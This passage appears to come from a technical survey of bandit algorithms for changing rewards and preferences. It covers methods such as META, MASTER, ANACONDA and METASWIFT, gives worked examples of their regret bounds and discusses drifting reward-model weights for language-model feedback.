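S still counts reversals too brief to matter. Suk and Kpotufe introduced significant shifts to exclude them. For options that return a score, the threshold is again about √(Kn) over n rounds, but the loss is measured against the best option. If one option succeeds 70% of the time and the other 30%, the worse one reaches the threshold after about 12 rounds, so a single 10-round reversal doesn't count. But if the two options swap success rates every 10 rounds, both reach the threshold within 40 rounds, so these reversals do count.

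Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, chooses at random among the options it has not rejected. It rejects an option that falls too far behind another over some interval, and it restarts only when it has rejected every option. From time to time it starts a "replay", which brings back all the rejected options for m rounds, where m is a power of 2. Smaller gaps between options take longer replays to detect. In the s-th round after a restart, a replay of length m starts with probability 1/√(ms). After 1,000 rounds, a 16-round replay starts about once every 126 rounds and a 256-round replay about once every 506 rounds.

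If there are N significant shifts, where N is never larger than S, META's regret is at most of order √((N+1)KT), up to logarithmic factors. Its regret is also at most of order √(KT) + (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), so it comes close to the best possible rate in terms of V without tuning. But the logarithmic factors are not small. The main theorem has a factor of log³ T, which is about 780 for 10,000 rounds. A refinement in the same paper reduces this to about 22 for two options, ignoring an unspecified constant.

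These guarantees assume that the rewards don't depend on the learner's choices. Suk and Kpotufe cite a proof by Marinov and Zimmert that no algorithm can achieve the √(ST) rate for every S if an adversary can time the changes in response to what the learner does.

### Running one algorithm over several durations

AdSwitch, ArmSwitch and META handle only a list of separate options. Wei and Luo designed MASTER for a much wider range of problems. It takes a base algorithm meant for fixed rewards, such as UCB, and adds a procedure for detecting change. The base algorithm must produce an optimistic estimate of the best available reward in each round.

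MASTER divides time into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. One copy of the base algorithm covers each whole block, and MASTER schedules shorter copies at random within it. In a block of 1,024 rounds, for example, each of the sixteen 64-round stretches gets its own copy with probability 1/4. In any round, MASTER follows only the shortest scheduled copy and pauses the others. A new copy has no record of which options were rejected before, so it tests every option again. If one of them has improved, the copy soon earns higher rewards.

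Two comparisons can trigger a restart. First, MASTER records the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block. The average reward should not exceed this estimate as long as nothing changes, so if a copy finishes with an average reward well above it, a rejected option has probably improved. Second, MASTER compares the average reward over the block with the average optimistic estimate. If the reward is much lower, the favorite has probably got worse.

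With UCB as the base algorithm, Wei and Luo give a regret bound of order

min{√(K(L+1)T), (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √(KT)},

up to logarithmic factors, without knowledge of L or V. AdSwitch already had the rate in L for separate options. MASTER's main contribution was to linear bandits, for which Wei and Luo claim rates of d√((L+1)T) and d · V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + d√T. According to them, windows, discounts and restarts at fixed intervals reach at best L^(1/3) · T^(2/3) in such problems, even when L is known. They also apply MASTER to tasks with states, and Wang extended it to options on a continuous scale, such as prices.

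### Thresholds out of reach

MASTER's detector can't trigger in runs of realistic length. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, worked this out from the constants in Wei and Luo's paper. To report that a rejected option has improved, a copy that runs for m rounds must beat the recorded limit by at least

54 · (log₂ T + 1) · log(T/δ) / √m,

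where δ is the allowed probability of error. For 10,000 rounds, this is about 71 even for the longest possible copy and the most lenient δ, but rewards lie between 0 and 1. The threshold doesn't fall below 1 until T reaches 1.24 billion. With the margins that Wei and Luo propose for two options, T must be at least 143 billion. The threshold for noticing that the favorite has got worse is a third as high, so by the same arithmetic it comes within reach at about 80 million rounds.

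The regret bound has a similar problem. With its constants included, it is at least

24 · (log₂ T + 1) · log T · √T · (1 + 15 log T).

For 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 44 million, although no learner can lose more than 10,000. The bound stays above the number of rounds, T, until T passes 4 × 10¹⁴. A system that collected a million judgments a day would reach 1.24 billion rounds in a little over three years and 4 × 10¹⁴ in about a million years.

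Gerogiannis and colleagues also ran simulations with five options and up to 100,000 rounds, and averaged the results across 4,000 runs. In one problem, each change moved the success rates of a random number of options by 0.1 to 0.4. In a harder one, the worst option became the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05 while the others stayed the same, so a learner that had stopped testing that option would miss the improvement.

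They compared MASTER with random restarts and with methods from quickest change detection, a branch of statistics for spotting changes in a data stream quickly with few false alarms. One of these methods, GLRklUCB, by Besson and colleagues, restarts a variant of UCB whenever a detector triggers and forces extra tests of every option. QCD+UCB and QCD+klUCB use the same kind of detector without forced tests. The table shows the average number of changes each method declared in 100,000 rounds when changes came at random times.

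| Method | Larger changes, about 10 | Larger changes, about 100 | Hidden improvements, about 10 | Hidden improvements, about 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASTER | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLRklUCB | 8.9 | 54 | 1.5 | 21 |
| QCD+UCB | 9.2 | 58 | 3.8 | 37 |
| QCD+klUCB | 8.2 | 49 | 1.3 | 13 |

MASTER never declared a change, and its regret was close to that of a learner that restarts at random in 5% of rounds. The methods with change detection had the lowest regret in both problems, but they declared only one to four changes when there were about ten hidden improvements. Missing an improvement of 0.05 for 10,000 rounds adds 500 to the regret, so even small improvements can matter in a long run.

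MASTER's proof is also in doubt. *DARLING* (2026), from the same research group as the critique, reports that one of the lemmas behind the regret bound contains an error that probably has no easy fix. Wei and Luo do not appear to have published a reply. The group has a competing method, so confirmation by researchers without one would strengthen the claim. If it is right, the linear-bandit rates above are unproved for MASTER, and so is Wang's extension, which assumes Wei and Luo's bound. AdSwitch, ArmSwitch and META have separate proofs.

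### Testing for a change directly

MASTER looks for signs that its regret bound has failed. A change detector looks at the rewards themselves, which takes far less data. A common one, the generalized likelihood ratio test, tries every way of splitting an option's n results into earlier and later ones. For a split after k results, it computes

k · kl(p₁, p) + (n − k) · kl(p₂, p),

where p₁ is the success rate before the split, p₂ the rate after it and p the rate overall. The function kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two success rates. The detector declares a change if the result for any split exceeds a threshold such as log(n^(3/2)/δ), where δ controls the rate of false alarms.

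Suppose δ is 0.01 and an option succeeds in 70% of its first 100 tests and in 30% of later ones. The detector triggers about 60 tests after the change. This happens quickly if the option is the one the learner usually picks, but if the learner tests it only once every 100 rounds, detection takes about 6,000 rounds.

Newer methods combine such detectors with existing bandit algorithms. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) does this for separate options whose rewards change abruptly. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues apply the approach much more widely in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, an October 2026 preprint. Their method, DAL, has three replaceable parts: a bandit algorithm for fixed rewards, a change detector and a schedule of forced tests. For linear bandits, they prove regret of order d√((L+1)T), up to logarithmic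 factors, without knowledge of L. The proof requires changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart for the detector to collect enough data.

In simulations with 50,000 rounds and about 9, 76 or 660 abrupt changes, DAL had lower regret than competing methods in nine kinds of bandit problem. The theorem doesn't explain this success. Under the paper's formula, with ten options to monitor, the forced tests after the start of a run would not recur for about 166,000 rounds, which is longer than the whole experiment. In most of the simulations, DAL also monitored the results of the base algorithm's choices, which probably accounts for much of the detection. Most of the abrupt changes also altered many rewards at once, usually including the reward of the favored option. We therefore learn little from these results about how well DAL finds a single rejected option that improves while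 it isn't being chosen.

The experiments also included gradual drift, which the theorem doesn't cover. They compared DAL with WeightUCB, a method that discounts old data and was told the true amount of variation. With yes-or-no rewards from a logistic model, WeightUCB had 3.4 times DAL's regret at the slowest drift. It did better than DAL only when the parameters could move by about a third of their maximum length in a single round. In linear bandits, the threshold was about a tenth. Both rates are extremely fast. DAL probably does better under slower drift because rewards look almost constant over the period it is using, and it restarts once the accumulated change becomes visible.

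### The cost of not knowing the budget

Even with better detectors, a learner has to keep testing the options it has rejected. Zhang's October 2026 preprint shows this for noise-free rewards, where one test reveals an option's exact value. It also proves that no single learner can match every learner that knows its variation budget.

The proof compares two cases in which rewards have no noise. A learner that knows the rewards won't change can try each option once and never check again, so it loses at most about K. A learner that knows V is 1/2 has to check for an improvement and loses about K + ½√(KT). A learner that isn't told which case it is in can't find out until it tests an option that has improved. If it checks rarely, it may miss the improvement for a long time, but checking often makes it lose far more than K when nothing changes.

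Zhang concludes that for any learner without a budget, some history of rewards makes its regret at least (T/K)^(1/4)/128 times the rate for a learner that knows V. For two options, this factor exceeds 1 only after about 540 million rounds, so the result mainly shows how the penalty grows. It is not known whether an algorithm could come close to this limit in general.

The penalty is much smaller when feedback is as noisy as human judgments are. Even an algorithm that is told the rewards are fixed can have regret of order √(KT), because it needs many tests to tell close options apart. Checking for changes adds about the same amount of regret, which is why META can come close to the best rate in V without being given V. The penalty is larger when one option is clearly better than the rest. Garivier and Moulines proved that protection against change then rules out the logarithmic regret that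 is possible with fixed rewards.

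## Learning from comparisons when the preferred option changes

A learner that receives scores soon detects when its favorite option gets worse, but one that receives only comparisons may not. Its regret is zero only if both options in the pair are the best one, so a learner that has fully settled on a favorite compares that option with itself. Such comparisons give no evidence that any option has changed.

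### A preference table for every round

If preferences drift, each round t has its own table of preference probabilities, P(a, b, t). Call P(a, b, t) − 1/2 the lead of a over b. If w(t) is the Condorcet winner in round t and the learner compares a(t) with b(t), then

dynamic regret = Σ ½ · [lead of w(t) over a(t) + lead of w(t) over b(t)],

with the sum running over the T rounds.

Suppose there are three options, and options 1 and 2 trade places partway through:

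| | 1 beats 2 | 1 beats 3 | 2 beats 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| After the change | 40% | 60% | 65% |

The Condorcet winner is option 1 before the change and option 2 after it. A learner that keeps comparing options 1 and 3 loses 0.075 per round before the change and 0.125 after it. A learner that always compares option 1 with itself loses nothing before the change and 0.1 per round after it.

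This benchmark requires a Condorcet winner in every round. No option is a Condorcet winner if option 1 beats option 2, option 2 beats option 3 and option 3 beats option 1, each 60% of the time.

Some results need two further conditions. Both assume that every round has a ranking in which each option beats those below it at least half the time, though the ranking may change from round to round. For any three options i, j and k, in order from best to worst, the conditions are

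strong stochastic transitivity (SST): lead(i, k) ≥ max{lead(i, j), lead(j, k)},

stochastic triangle inequality (STI): lead(i, k) ≤ lead(i, j) + lead(j, k).

Suppose option 1 beats option 2 60% of the time, and option 2 beats option 3 60% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) then requires option 1 to beat option 3 at least 60% of the time, and the stochastic triangle inequality (STI) allows at most 70%. The Bradley–Terry model, which always satisfies both conditions, gives 69%.

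Real raters may not satisfy the stochastic triangle inequality (STI) or strong stochastic transitivity (SST). They could violate STI if they barely notice a small difference between two answers but react strongly to one twice as large. Suppose options 1, 2 and 3 are ranked from best to worst. Raters could violate SST if they clearly prefer option 1 to the similar option 2, but split almost evenly between options 1 and 3 because the two are so different. When both conditions hold, a learner can draw conclusions about pairs it hasn't compared. For example, if option 2 is nearly even with both option 1 and option 3, STI guarantees that options 1 and 3 are nearly even too.

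### Two learners playing against each other

*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) gave the first dynamic regret bounds for learning from comparisons. Its algorithm, DEX3.S, runs two copies of a variant of Exp3.S, and each copy picks one of the two options to compare. The copy whose option wins receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0. Each copy gets a higher reward by choosing options that beat the other's choice, so both move toward the Condorcet winner.

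The proof uses an identity that relates the learner's regret to the regret of the two copies. Suppose the copies choose a and b in a round whose best option is w. By choosing w instead, one copy would have raised its chance of winning by P(w, b) − P(a, b), and the other by P(w, a) − P(b, a). Because P(a, b) and P(b, a) add up to 1, these gains total P(w, a) + P(w, b) − 1, which is twice the learner's regret for that round. Saha and Gupta could therefore bound each copy's regret separately, using methods developed for scores.

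If the learner knows S, its regret is at most of order √((S + 1)KT), up to logarithmic factors, which papers usually shorten to √(SKT). If it doesn't know S, the bound rises to about S√(KT). If it knows the variation budget V instead, the bound is of order V^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Saha and Gupta also prove that no learner can improve on the rates for known S or known V by more than logarithmic factors. These are the same rates as for scores, so having only comparisons does not make the worst case much harder by these measures.

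Saha and Gupta call S the number of effective switches in the preference relations. Their formal definition counts every change in the preference table, but their proof works for any sequence of benchmark options that switches S times, so it still holds if S counts only changes of the Condorcet winner.

Their simulations are a weak test of adaptation. Each change in preferences shifted the win probabilities by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.05, so an option with a clear lead would usually have kept it. With ten options and ten periods of fixed preferences, DEX3.S did only slightly better in long runs than REX3, an earlier algorithm with no guarantee on dynamic regret.

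### Keeping the winner in every pair

If a system shows people two options and lets them keep the better one, the quality of the worse one may not matter. *Piecewise-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Hüllermeier and Bengs, 2024) studies this case using weak regret, which counts only the better option of each pair. Weak regret is zero whenever the pair includes the Condorcet winner. The regret defined above, which averages over both options, is called strong regret.

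Weak regret makes exploration free once the learner has found the winner, because it can keep the winner in every pair and use the other place to test rejected options. Kolpaczki and colleagues use this in an algorithm called Beat the Winner Reset:

1. Choose one option at random as the incumbent and put the others in a queue in random order.
2. Compare the incumbent with the option at the front of the queue until one of them has won a set number of times.
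3. Make the winner the incumbent and send the loser to the back of the queue.
4. Require more wins in the next contest if the incumbent won, or go back to the starting number if the challenger won.

An older algorithm, Beat the Winner, lengthens the contests after each one, whichever option wins, so an option that improves late in a run needs many wins to become the incumbent. The reset in step 4 makes the contests short again as soon as an incumbent loses.

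With L changes in preferences, the weak regret of Beat the Winner Reset is at most of order

K(L + 1)/Δ² · log(K + T),

where Δ is the Condorcet winner's smallest lead over any other option in any stretch. The learner doesn't need to know L or T, but it does need to know Δ. This is a strong requirement when preferences drift, and if they drift gradually through a tie, Δ can be close to zero.

The bound grows only with the logarithm of T, even though preferences change. When feedback comes as scores, Garivier and Moulines showed that no learner protected against change can achieve logarithmic regret. Weak regret avoids this problem because testing rejected options adds no regret, so the learner never has to stop testing them. But the constant is large. With ten options, five stretches of fixed preferences and Δ = 0.1, the bound exceeds T until T reaches about 1.6 million. And if Δ can shrink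 as T grows, Kolpaczki and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee weak regret below order √(K(L + 1)T).

Monitored Dueling Bandits (MDB) addresses strong regret by combining a change detector with any dueling bandit algorithm designed for fixed preferences. In a fixed share of rounds, MDB compares all pairs in rotation. It keeps a window of recent results for each pair and restarts the base algorithm if the win rates in the older and newer halves of a window differ by more than a threshold.

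Checking every pair is slow. Ten options form 45 pairs, so if a tenth of the rounds are tests, each pair is tested once every 450 rounds. With a window of 100 results per pair, the newer half takes 22,500 rounds to fill with results from after a change, although a large change may trigger the detector sooner.

MDB's regret is of order K√((L + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors, plus the base algorithm's regret in each stretch. A version for weak regret, called DETECT, adds only about K(L + 1) log T to the base algorithm's regret. For both, the developer must choose settings such as the window length in advance, and good values depend on T and on future changes.

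### Adapting to an unknown number of changes

Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm, ANACONDA, doesn't need to know how often the winner changes. It uses random replays and restarts much as META does for scores. But with comparisons, the learner can't directly measure an option's loss against the current Condorcet winner, because it doesn't know which option that is. ANACONDA therefore rejects an option if any single other option builds up a large total lead over it during some interval. Kleine Buening and Saha prove that this keeps dynamic regret low if the replays come at suitable times.

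As long as every round has a Condorcet winner, the regret of ANACONDA is at most of order K√((S + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors. The factor is K instead of √K because ANACONDA explores by drawing both options at random from those still in play. With ten options in play, a particular ordered pair comes up on average only once in 100 rounds. If SST and STI hold, S can be replaced by L̃, the number of significant shifts.

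In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, Suk and Agarwal (2023) reduced the factor K to √K. Their algorithm, METASWIFT, always includes a current candidate in the pair and draws only the other option at random. With ten options, it compares the candidate with each option about once every ten rounds.

Earlier algorithms for fixed preferences explored efficiently by working out a rough ranking of the options. This doesn't work if the lower ranks keep changing, because the learner would have to test poor options forever. METASWIFT avoids ranking the options by adding up each one's estimated leads over the candidates used so far. It switches to a new candidate when one of these totals becomes large enough.

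If SST and STI hold in every round, the regret of METASWIFT is at most of order √(K(L̃ + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors, without knowledge of L̃. Papers usually shorten this to √(K L̃ T). The proof uses an inequality that holds for the winner w and any two options b and c under these conditions:

lead(w, c) ≤ 2 · lead(w, b) + lead(b, c).

If option b is nearly as good as the winner and option c does well against b, then c can't be much worse than the winner either. The learner can therefore judge c without comparing it with the winner, or even knowing which option is the winner.

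Suk and Agarwal tested the algorithms in simulations with ten options and 50,000 rounds. Each option beat the next one in the ranking two-thirds of the time, and each change shuffled the ranking at random. The preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, so both conditions held exactly. The table shows average regret over 50 runs.

| Algorithm | No changes | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
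| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
| Interleaved Filtering (for fixed preferences) | 140 | 14,142 |
| Random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

METASWIFT, which protects against change, lost about 22 times as much as Interleaved Filtering when nothing changed, but less than a quarter as much when there were four changes. The theorem's bound is too loose to be useful in a run of this length. No learner can lose more than 25,000 in 50,000 rounds, but the bound for four changes is about 2 million, ignoring an unspecified constant, because its factor of log³ T is about 1,270.

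### A safe option that no learner can identify

Suk and Agarwal also proved that SST and STI are both necessary for such a guarantee. Without them, a learner's regret can be proportional to T even if there are no significant shifts.

Their proof uses three options and two preference tables with opposite rankings:

| | 1 beats 2 | 1 beats 3 | 2 beats 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table A (ranking 1, 2, 3) | 1/2 + ε | 1 | 1/2 + ε |
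| Table B (ranking 3, 2, 1) | 1/2 − ε | 0 | 1/2 − ε |

Before the run begins, an adversary tosses a fair coin for every round to decide which table applies. The number ε is smaller than 1/√T.

Option 2 is never the winner, but it trails the winner by only ε in every round. Always choosing it would give a total regret of less than √T, which is too little for a significant shift. Options 1 and 3 are unsafe because each is the winner in about half the rounds and loses to the winner with certainty in the other half, so each trails the winner by 1/4 per round on average.

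The learner cannot find out that option 2 is the safe one. Option 1 always beats option 3 under table A and always loses to it under table B, so the result of comparing them is a fair coin toss. The same is true of the other two pairs, because +ε and −ε cancel out. The adversary's coin tosses are independent, so past results don't help.

The rest of the proof counts the learner's choices, two per round and 2T in total. Regret averages over the two options in a pair, so each choice of option 1 or 3 adds 1/8 to the expected regret. To keep its expected regret below T/8, the learner must, on average, choose options 1 and 3 fewer than T times combined, and therefore option 2 more than T times.

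Now suppose options 2 and 3 swap roles in both tables. Every comparison is still a fair coin toss, so the learner makes the same choices on average and still picks option 2 more than T times. But option 2 is now unsafe, so each choice of it adds 1/8 to the regret, for a total of more than T/8. Any learner therefore has expected regret of at least T/8 in one of the two cases. Since this is an average over the adversary's coin tosses, some particular sequence of tables must give the learner at least that much regret.

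With 10,000 rounds and ε = 0.005, always choosing option 2 gives a loss of 50 in the original case but about 2,500 after the swap. No learner can guarantee a loss below 1,250 in both cases. A bound of order √(K(L̃ + 1)T) would have been about 173, ignoring constants and logarithms.

If the learner saw scores, it could identify the safe option by choosing it and observing its high average score, because that option is nearly the best in every round. Comparisons show only relative quality. Option 2 barely loses to the best option and barely beats the worst one, so on its record alone it looks no better than the others.

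These tables satisfy SST but not STI, because option 1 leads option 3 by 1/2 under table A, while option 1's lead over option 2 and option 2's lead over option 3 add up to only 2ε. Suk and Agarwal give a similar construction that satisfies STI but not SST. Option 1 loses to each of the others by only ε, while one of options 2 and 3 beats the other with certainty, and which one does so changes at random. The safe option is now option 1, and the learner again can't identify it, so neither condition is enough on its own.

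The result is consistent with the bounds in terms of L, S and V. The table and the winner both change in about half the rounds. Each change moves the probability that option 1 beats option 3 by 1, so L, S and V are all about T/2. The formula √(SKT) then gives about 1.2T, and V^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) gives about 1.1T. Both are above T/2, the most that any learner can lose, so the bounds hold here but don't limit the loss any further.

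People are unlikely to reverse their preferences at random from one round to the next, but disagreement between raters can produce the same data. Suppose half the raters hold one ranking, half hold the opposite, and a randomly chosen rater gives feedback in each round. A learner that aims to please the current rater faces the same problem unless it can tell the two groups apart.

### Borda and Condorcet winners

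The Borda winner is a benchmark that does not require these conditions. It is the option with the highest Borda score, which is the probability of beating an option drawn at random from all K, with a comparison against itself counted as 50%. Unlike a Condorcet winner, a Borda winner always exists. The two winners can differ, but they are the same if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the option with the highest reward then has the best chance against every opponent.

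Suppose option 1 beats each of the other two 55% of the time, and option 2 always beats option 3. The Borda scores are about 53% for option 1, 65% for option 2 and 32% for option 3. Option 1 is the Condorcet winner, but option 2 is the Borda winner because it always beats option 3.

If options 2 and 3 then trade places every round, a learner that always chooses option 1 still has no Condorcet regret. But the Borda winner changes every round, and the learner loses about 0.12 in Borda score per round. For this benchmark, Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, say a significant shift occurs once every option has lost at least K^(1/3) · n^(2/3) over some interval of n rounds since the last shift. Option 1 takes about 1,900 rounds to reach this threshold and the other two reach it sooner, so the same history has a significant shift about every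 1,900 rounds against the Borda winner and none against the Condorcet winner.

If L̃ counts the significant shifts for the Borda benchmark, the regret of Suk and Agarwal's algorithm is at most of order

(L̃ + 1)^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm doesn't need to know L̃, and the bound requires no conditions on the preferences. Suk and Agarwal also prove a matching lower bound. Earlier, Saha and Gupta had a weaker bound for Borda regret, which grows as T^(5/6) and requires knowledge of S.

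The construction behind the T/8 result is consistent with this guarantee. In that construction, each of the three options has a Borda score that is on average 1/6 below the best score in each round, so none of them is safe. The number of significant shifts therefore grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound.

The Borda benchmark has a higher rate of regret even when preferences are fixed. The best possible rate is then K^(1/3) · T^(2/3), compared with √(KT) for the Condorcet winner. To estimate a Borda score, the learner must compare an option with weak opponents as well as strong ones, and every choice of a weak opponent adds to its regret. If preferences change between L̃ + 1 stretches of equal length, the learner pays this cost anew in each stretch, for a total of

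(L̃ + 1) · K^(1/3) · (T/(L̃ + 1))^(2/3),

which is the bound above. With ten options, 50,000 rounds and four significant shifts, it comes to 5,000. The Condorcet rate √(K(L̃ + 1)T) gives about 1,580, but the two figures measure losses against different benchmarks.

The Borda winner also depends on which options are available. In the example above, removing option 3 makes option 1 the Borda winner, although nobody's preferences have changed. A language model's responses change during training, so the Borda winner among them could change for this reason alone. The Condorcet winner stays the same when another option is removed.

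Suk and Agarwal also generalize the Borda score by giving some opponents more weight than others. If all the weight is on the Condorcet winner, the loss in weighted score is the same as Condorcet regret. This yields a guarantee for Condorcet regret that doesn't need STI and replaces SST with the weaker condition that, against any given opponent, the Condorcet winner is at least as likely to win as any other option. This condition allows the other options to beat one another in cycles.

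In this guarantee, a change counts only when no single option has stayed close to the winner since the last counted change. To be close after n rounds, an option's win rate against every opponent must have been within (K²/n)^(1/3) of the winner's in every round. If these changes divide the rounds into A stretches, regret is at most of order A^(1/3) · K^(2/3) · T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. In the T/8 construction, a change counts about every 72 rounds, because option 2's chance of beating the worst option is far below the winner's. The bound is then about T/2, so there is again no contradiction.

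The new bound is better than ANACONDA's when the winner changes often but some option always stays close to it. With ten options, 50,000 rounds and A equal to 1, the new bound is about 6,300 however often the winner changes. ANACONDA's bound reaches 25,000, the largest possible loss, once the winner changes about 125 times.

The table compares the algorithms, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors of T in the bounds that are not themselves logarithmic.

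| Algorithm | Assumption about preferences | What it must know, besides T | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEX3.S | Condorcet winner | S | √((S + 1)KT) |
| DEX3.S, tuned for V | Condorcet winner | V | V^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) |
| Beat the Winner Reset | Condorcet winner | Δ (but not T) | K(L + 1)/Δ² · log(K + T), weak regret |
| MDB | Condorcet winner | Amount of change | K√((L + 1)T), plus base algorithm |
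| DETECT | Condorcet winner | Amount of change | K(L + 1) log T, plus base algorithm, weak regret |
| ANACONDA | Condorcet winner | Nothing | K√((S + 1)T) |
| METASWIFT | SST and STI | Nothing | √(K(L̃ + 1)T) |
| Weighted Borda, Condorcet regret | Winner does best against every opponent | Nothing | A^(1/3) · K^(2/3) · T^(2/3) |
| Weighted Borda, Borda regret | None | Nothing | (L̃ + 1)^(1/3) · K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) |

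### Comparing nearby settings

All the bounds in the table grow with the number of options, so they don't apply to settings that can take any value in a range, such as the weights in a mixture of rewards or a parameter that controls how a language model samples text. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, August 2026) showed how to adjust such settings with one comparison per round.

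Online convex optimization is the problem of choosing a point in each round to keep a changing loss function low. The loss must be convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Standard algorithms use the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and move the other way. A rater's answer contains no gradient, so Lu and colleagues estimate one:

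1. A standard algorithm, such as gradient descent, proposes a point x with d coordinates.
2. The learner draws a random direction u of length 1 and asks a rater to compare x + ru with x − ru, where r is a small distance.
3. It sets o to 1 if the rater prefers x + ru and to −1 otherwise.
4. It passes −d/(2γr) · o · u to the standard algorithm as an estimate of the gradient.

The number γ describes how strongly raters respond to a small difference in loss. In the Bradley–Terry model, with loss as negative reward, γ is 1/2. With two coordinates and r = 0.05, each estimate has length 40, regardless of how steep the loss is. A single estimate is therefore mostly noise, but on average the estimates point in roughly the right direction.

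A smaller distance r makes the estimates noisier, which adds regret of order √T/r. A larger r increases their bias and moves both compared points further from x, which adds regret of order rT. The two terms are equal when r is about T^(−1/4), which gives regret of order T^(3/4) against the best fixed point.

If the benchmark moves, regret also depends on the total distance P that it travels. The bound becomes

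T^(3/4) · √(1 + P/D),

where D is the greatest distance between any two allowed points. The learner doesn't need to know P. It runs several copies of gradient descent with different step sizes, gives more weight to those that do well and updates all of them from the same comparison. For 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants, the bound is 1,000 if the benchmark stays still and 2,000 if it travels three times the distance D. The bound grows more slowly than T as long as P grows more slowly than √T.

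Lu and colleagues prove faster rates for losses with more structure, down to about √T for losses that are smooth and curve upward everywhere by at least a known amount. They prove that √T rate only against a fixed benchmark, and their bound for a moving benchmark is still T^(3/4) · √(1 + P/D).

The method also assumes that γ is known and constant. If raters became less decisive over time, the learner would underestimate the gradient and adjust its settings too slowly. The learner must also be able to change an option slightly in any direction. This is possible for numerical settings, but not for whole responses, which are separate pieces of text.

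## Reward models whose parameters drift, and tasks with several steps

In a linear bandit, options share features, so the learner can test one option and learn about others. Reward models can use features in the same way. The vector φ(x, y) lists the d features of response y to prompt x, such as its politeness and level of detail. In a neural reward model, the features are the inputs to the output layer. If the reward is the weighted sum θ · φ(x, y), comparing responses to one prompt helps the learner estimate the weights θ, which apply to every prompt.

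When preferences drift, the weights change from round to round, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(A preferred to B in round t) = σ(θ_t · z), where z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B).

Suppose response A has one more unit of detail than response B and the two are otherwise alike. If the weight on detail falls from 0.85 to −0.85, A's win rate falls from 70% to 30%, and the same happens to every such pair on every other prompt. The learner can therefore discover, without retesting it, that a response it rejected long ago is now the better one, as long as it has recently compared responses that differ in how much detail they have. If all its responses now have equally little detail, the labels contain no information about that weight.

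This model is closely related to the logistic bandit, in which a learner picks one option with features z and gets a yes-or-no answer, such as a click or a thumbs-up. The probability of a yes is σ(θ_t · z). Logistic bandits are a special case of generalized linear bandits, where the mean reward can be any known increasing function of a weighted sum of the features. Estimating the weights from comparisons is the same statistical problem, but a logistic bandit algorithm is designed to maximize the probability of a yes, which in a comparison would mean pairing the best response with the worst. The regret bounds below therefore apply to yes-or-no ratings of single responses, and only the estimation methods carry over directly to comparisons.

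### Noise and stale data

The usual way to track drifting weights is a discounted likelihood. In round t, the learner chooses the θ that minimizes

Σ γ^(t−1−s) · ℓ(s, θ) + (λ/2) · |θ|²,

with the sum running over all earlier rounds s. Here ℓ(s, θ) is minus the logarithm of the probability that θ gives to the answer in round s. For a comparison, this is the ordinary reward-model loss. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and the term with λ discourages extreme weights. Son and colleagues use the same kind of discounting in a version of DPO. The learner's memory, m = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of recent labels that count. It is 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

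*Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift* (Faury, Russac and colleagues, 2021) splits the estimation error into two parts. It uses a noise-free estimate, which is the one the learner would get if it saw the true probability behind each answer instead of the answer itself. Noise causes the gap between this estimate and the learner's actual one, and stale data causes the gap between the noise-free estimate and the current weights.

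If a learner pools 1,000 labels on the pair above, half from before the reversal and half from after, it would estimate the weight on detail as 0 in the absence of noise, but the current weight is −0.85. The old labels therefore cause an error of 0.85, while noise typically adds about 0.06.

Shared features also allow stale data to distort weights that haven't changed. Suppose scores are noiseless, and the weight on detail rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the weight on politeness stays at 0.5. Before the change, the learner tried only a response with one unit of each, which scored 1. After it, the learner tried only a response with one unit of detail and half a unit of politeness, which scored 0.85. The only weights that fit both scores are 0.7 for detail and 0.3 for politeness. The learner now underestimates the weight on politeness by 0.2, twice the amount by which the weight on detail changed.

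For this reason, regret bounds for options with shared features grow faster than those for separate options. For linear rewards, Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2023), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits*, bound the regret by about

V · m^(3/2) + dT/√m,

where V is the total length of the changes in θ. With separate options, the cost of stale data was only about V · m. The two terms are equal when m = √(dT/V), and each is then d^(3/4) · V^(1/4) · T^(3/4). With ten features, 10,000 rounds and V = 1, the best memory is about 316 rounds and the bound is about 5,600. The earlier bound was about 7,500, and the lower bound of Cheung and colleagues is about 2,150. The improvement comes only from taking the number of features into account when setting γ.

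For generalized linear bandits, Faury and colleagues give a bound that grows as T^(4/5). Their choice of γ corresponds to a stale-data penalty of order V · m². If each option uses only one feature, stale data on one weight can't distort another, and the bound improves to T^(2/3). Real responses combine many features, so this exception is of little use for language models. No one has shown whether T^(2/3) is achievable when options combine features and the available options change from round to round.

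### What a lopsided preference hides

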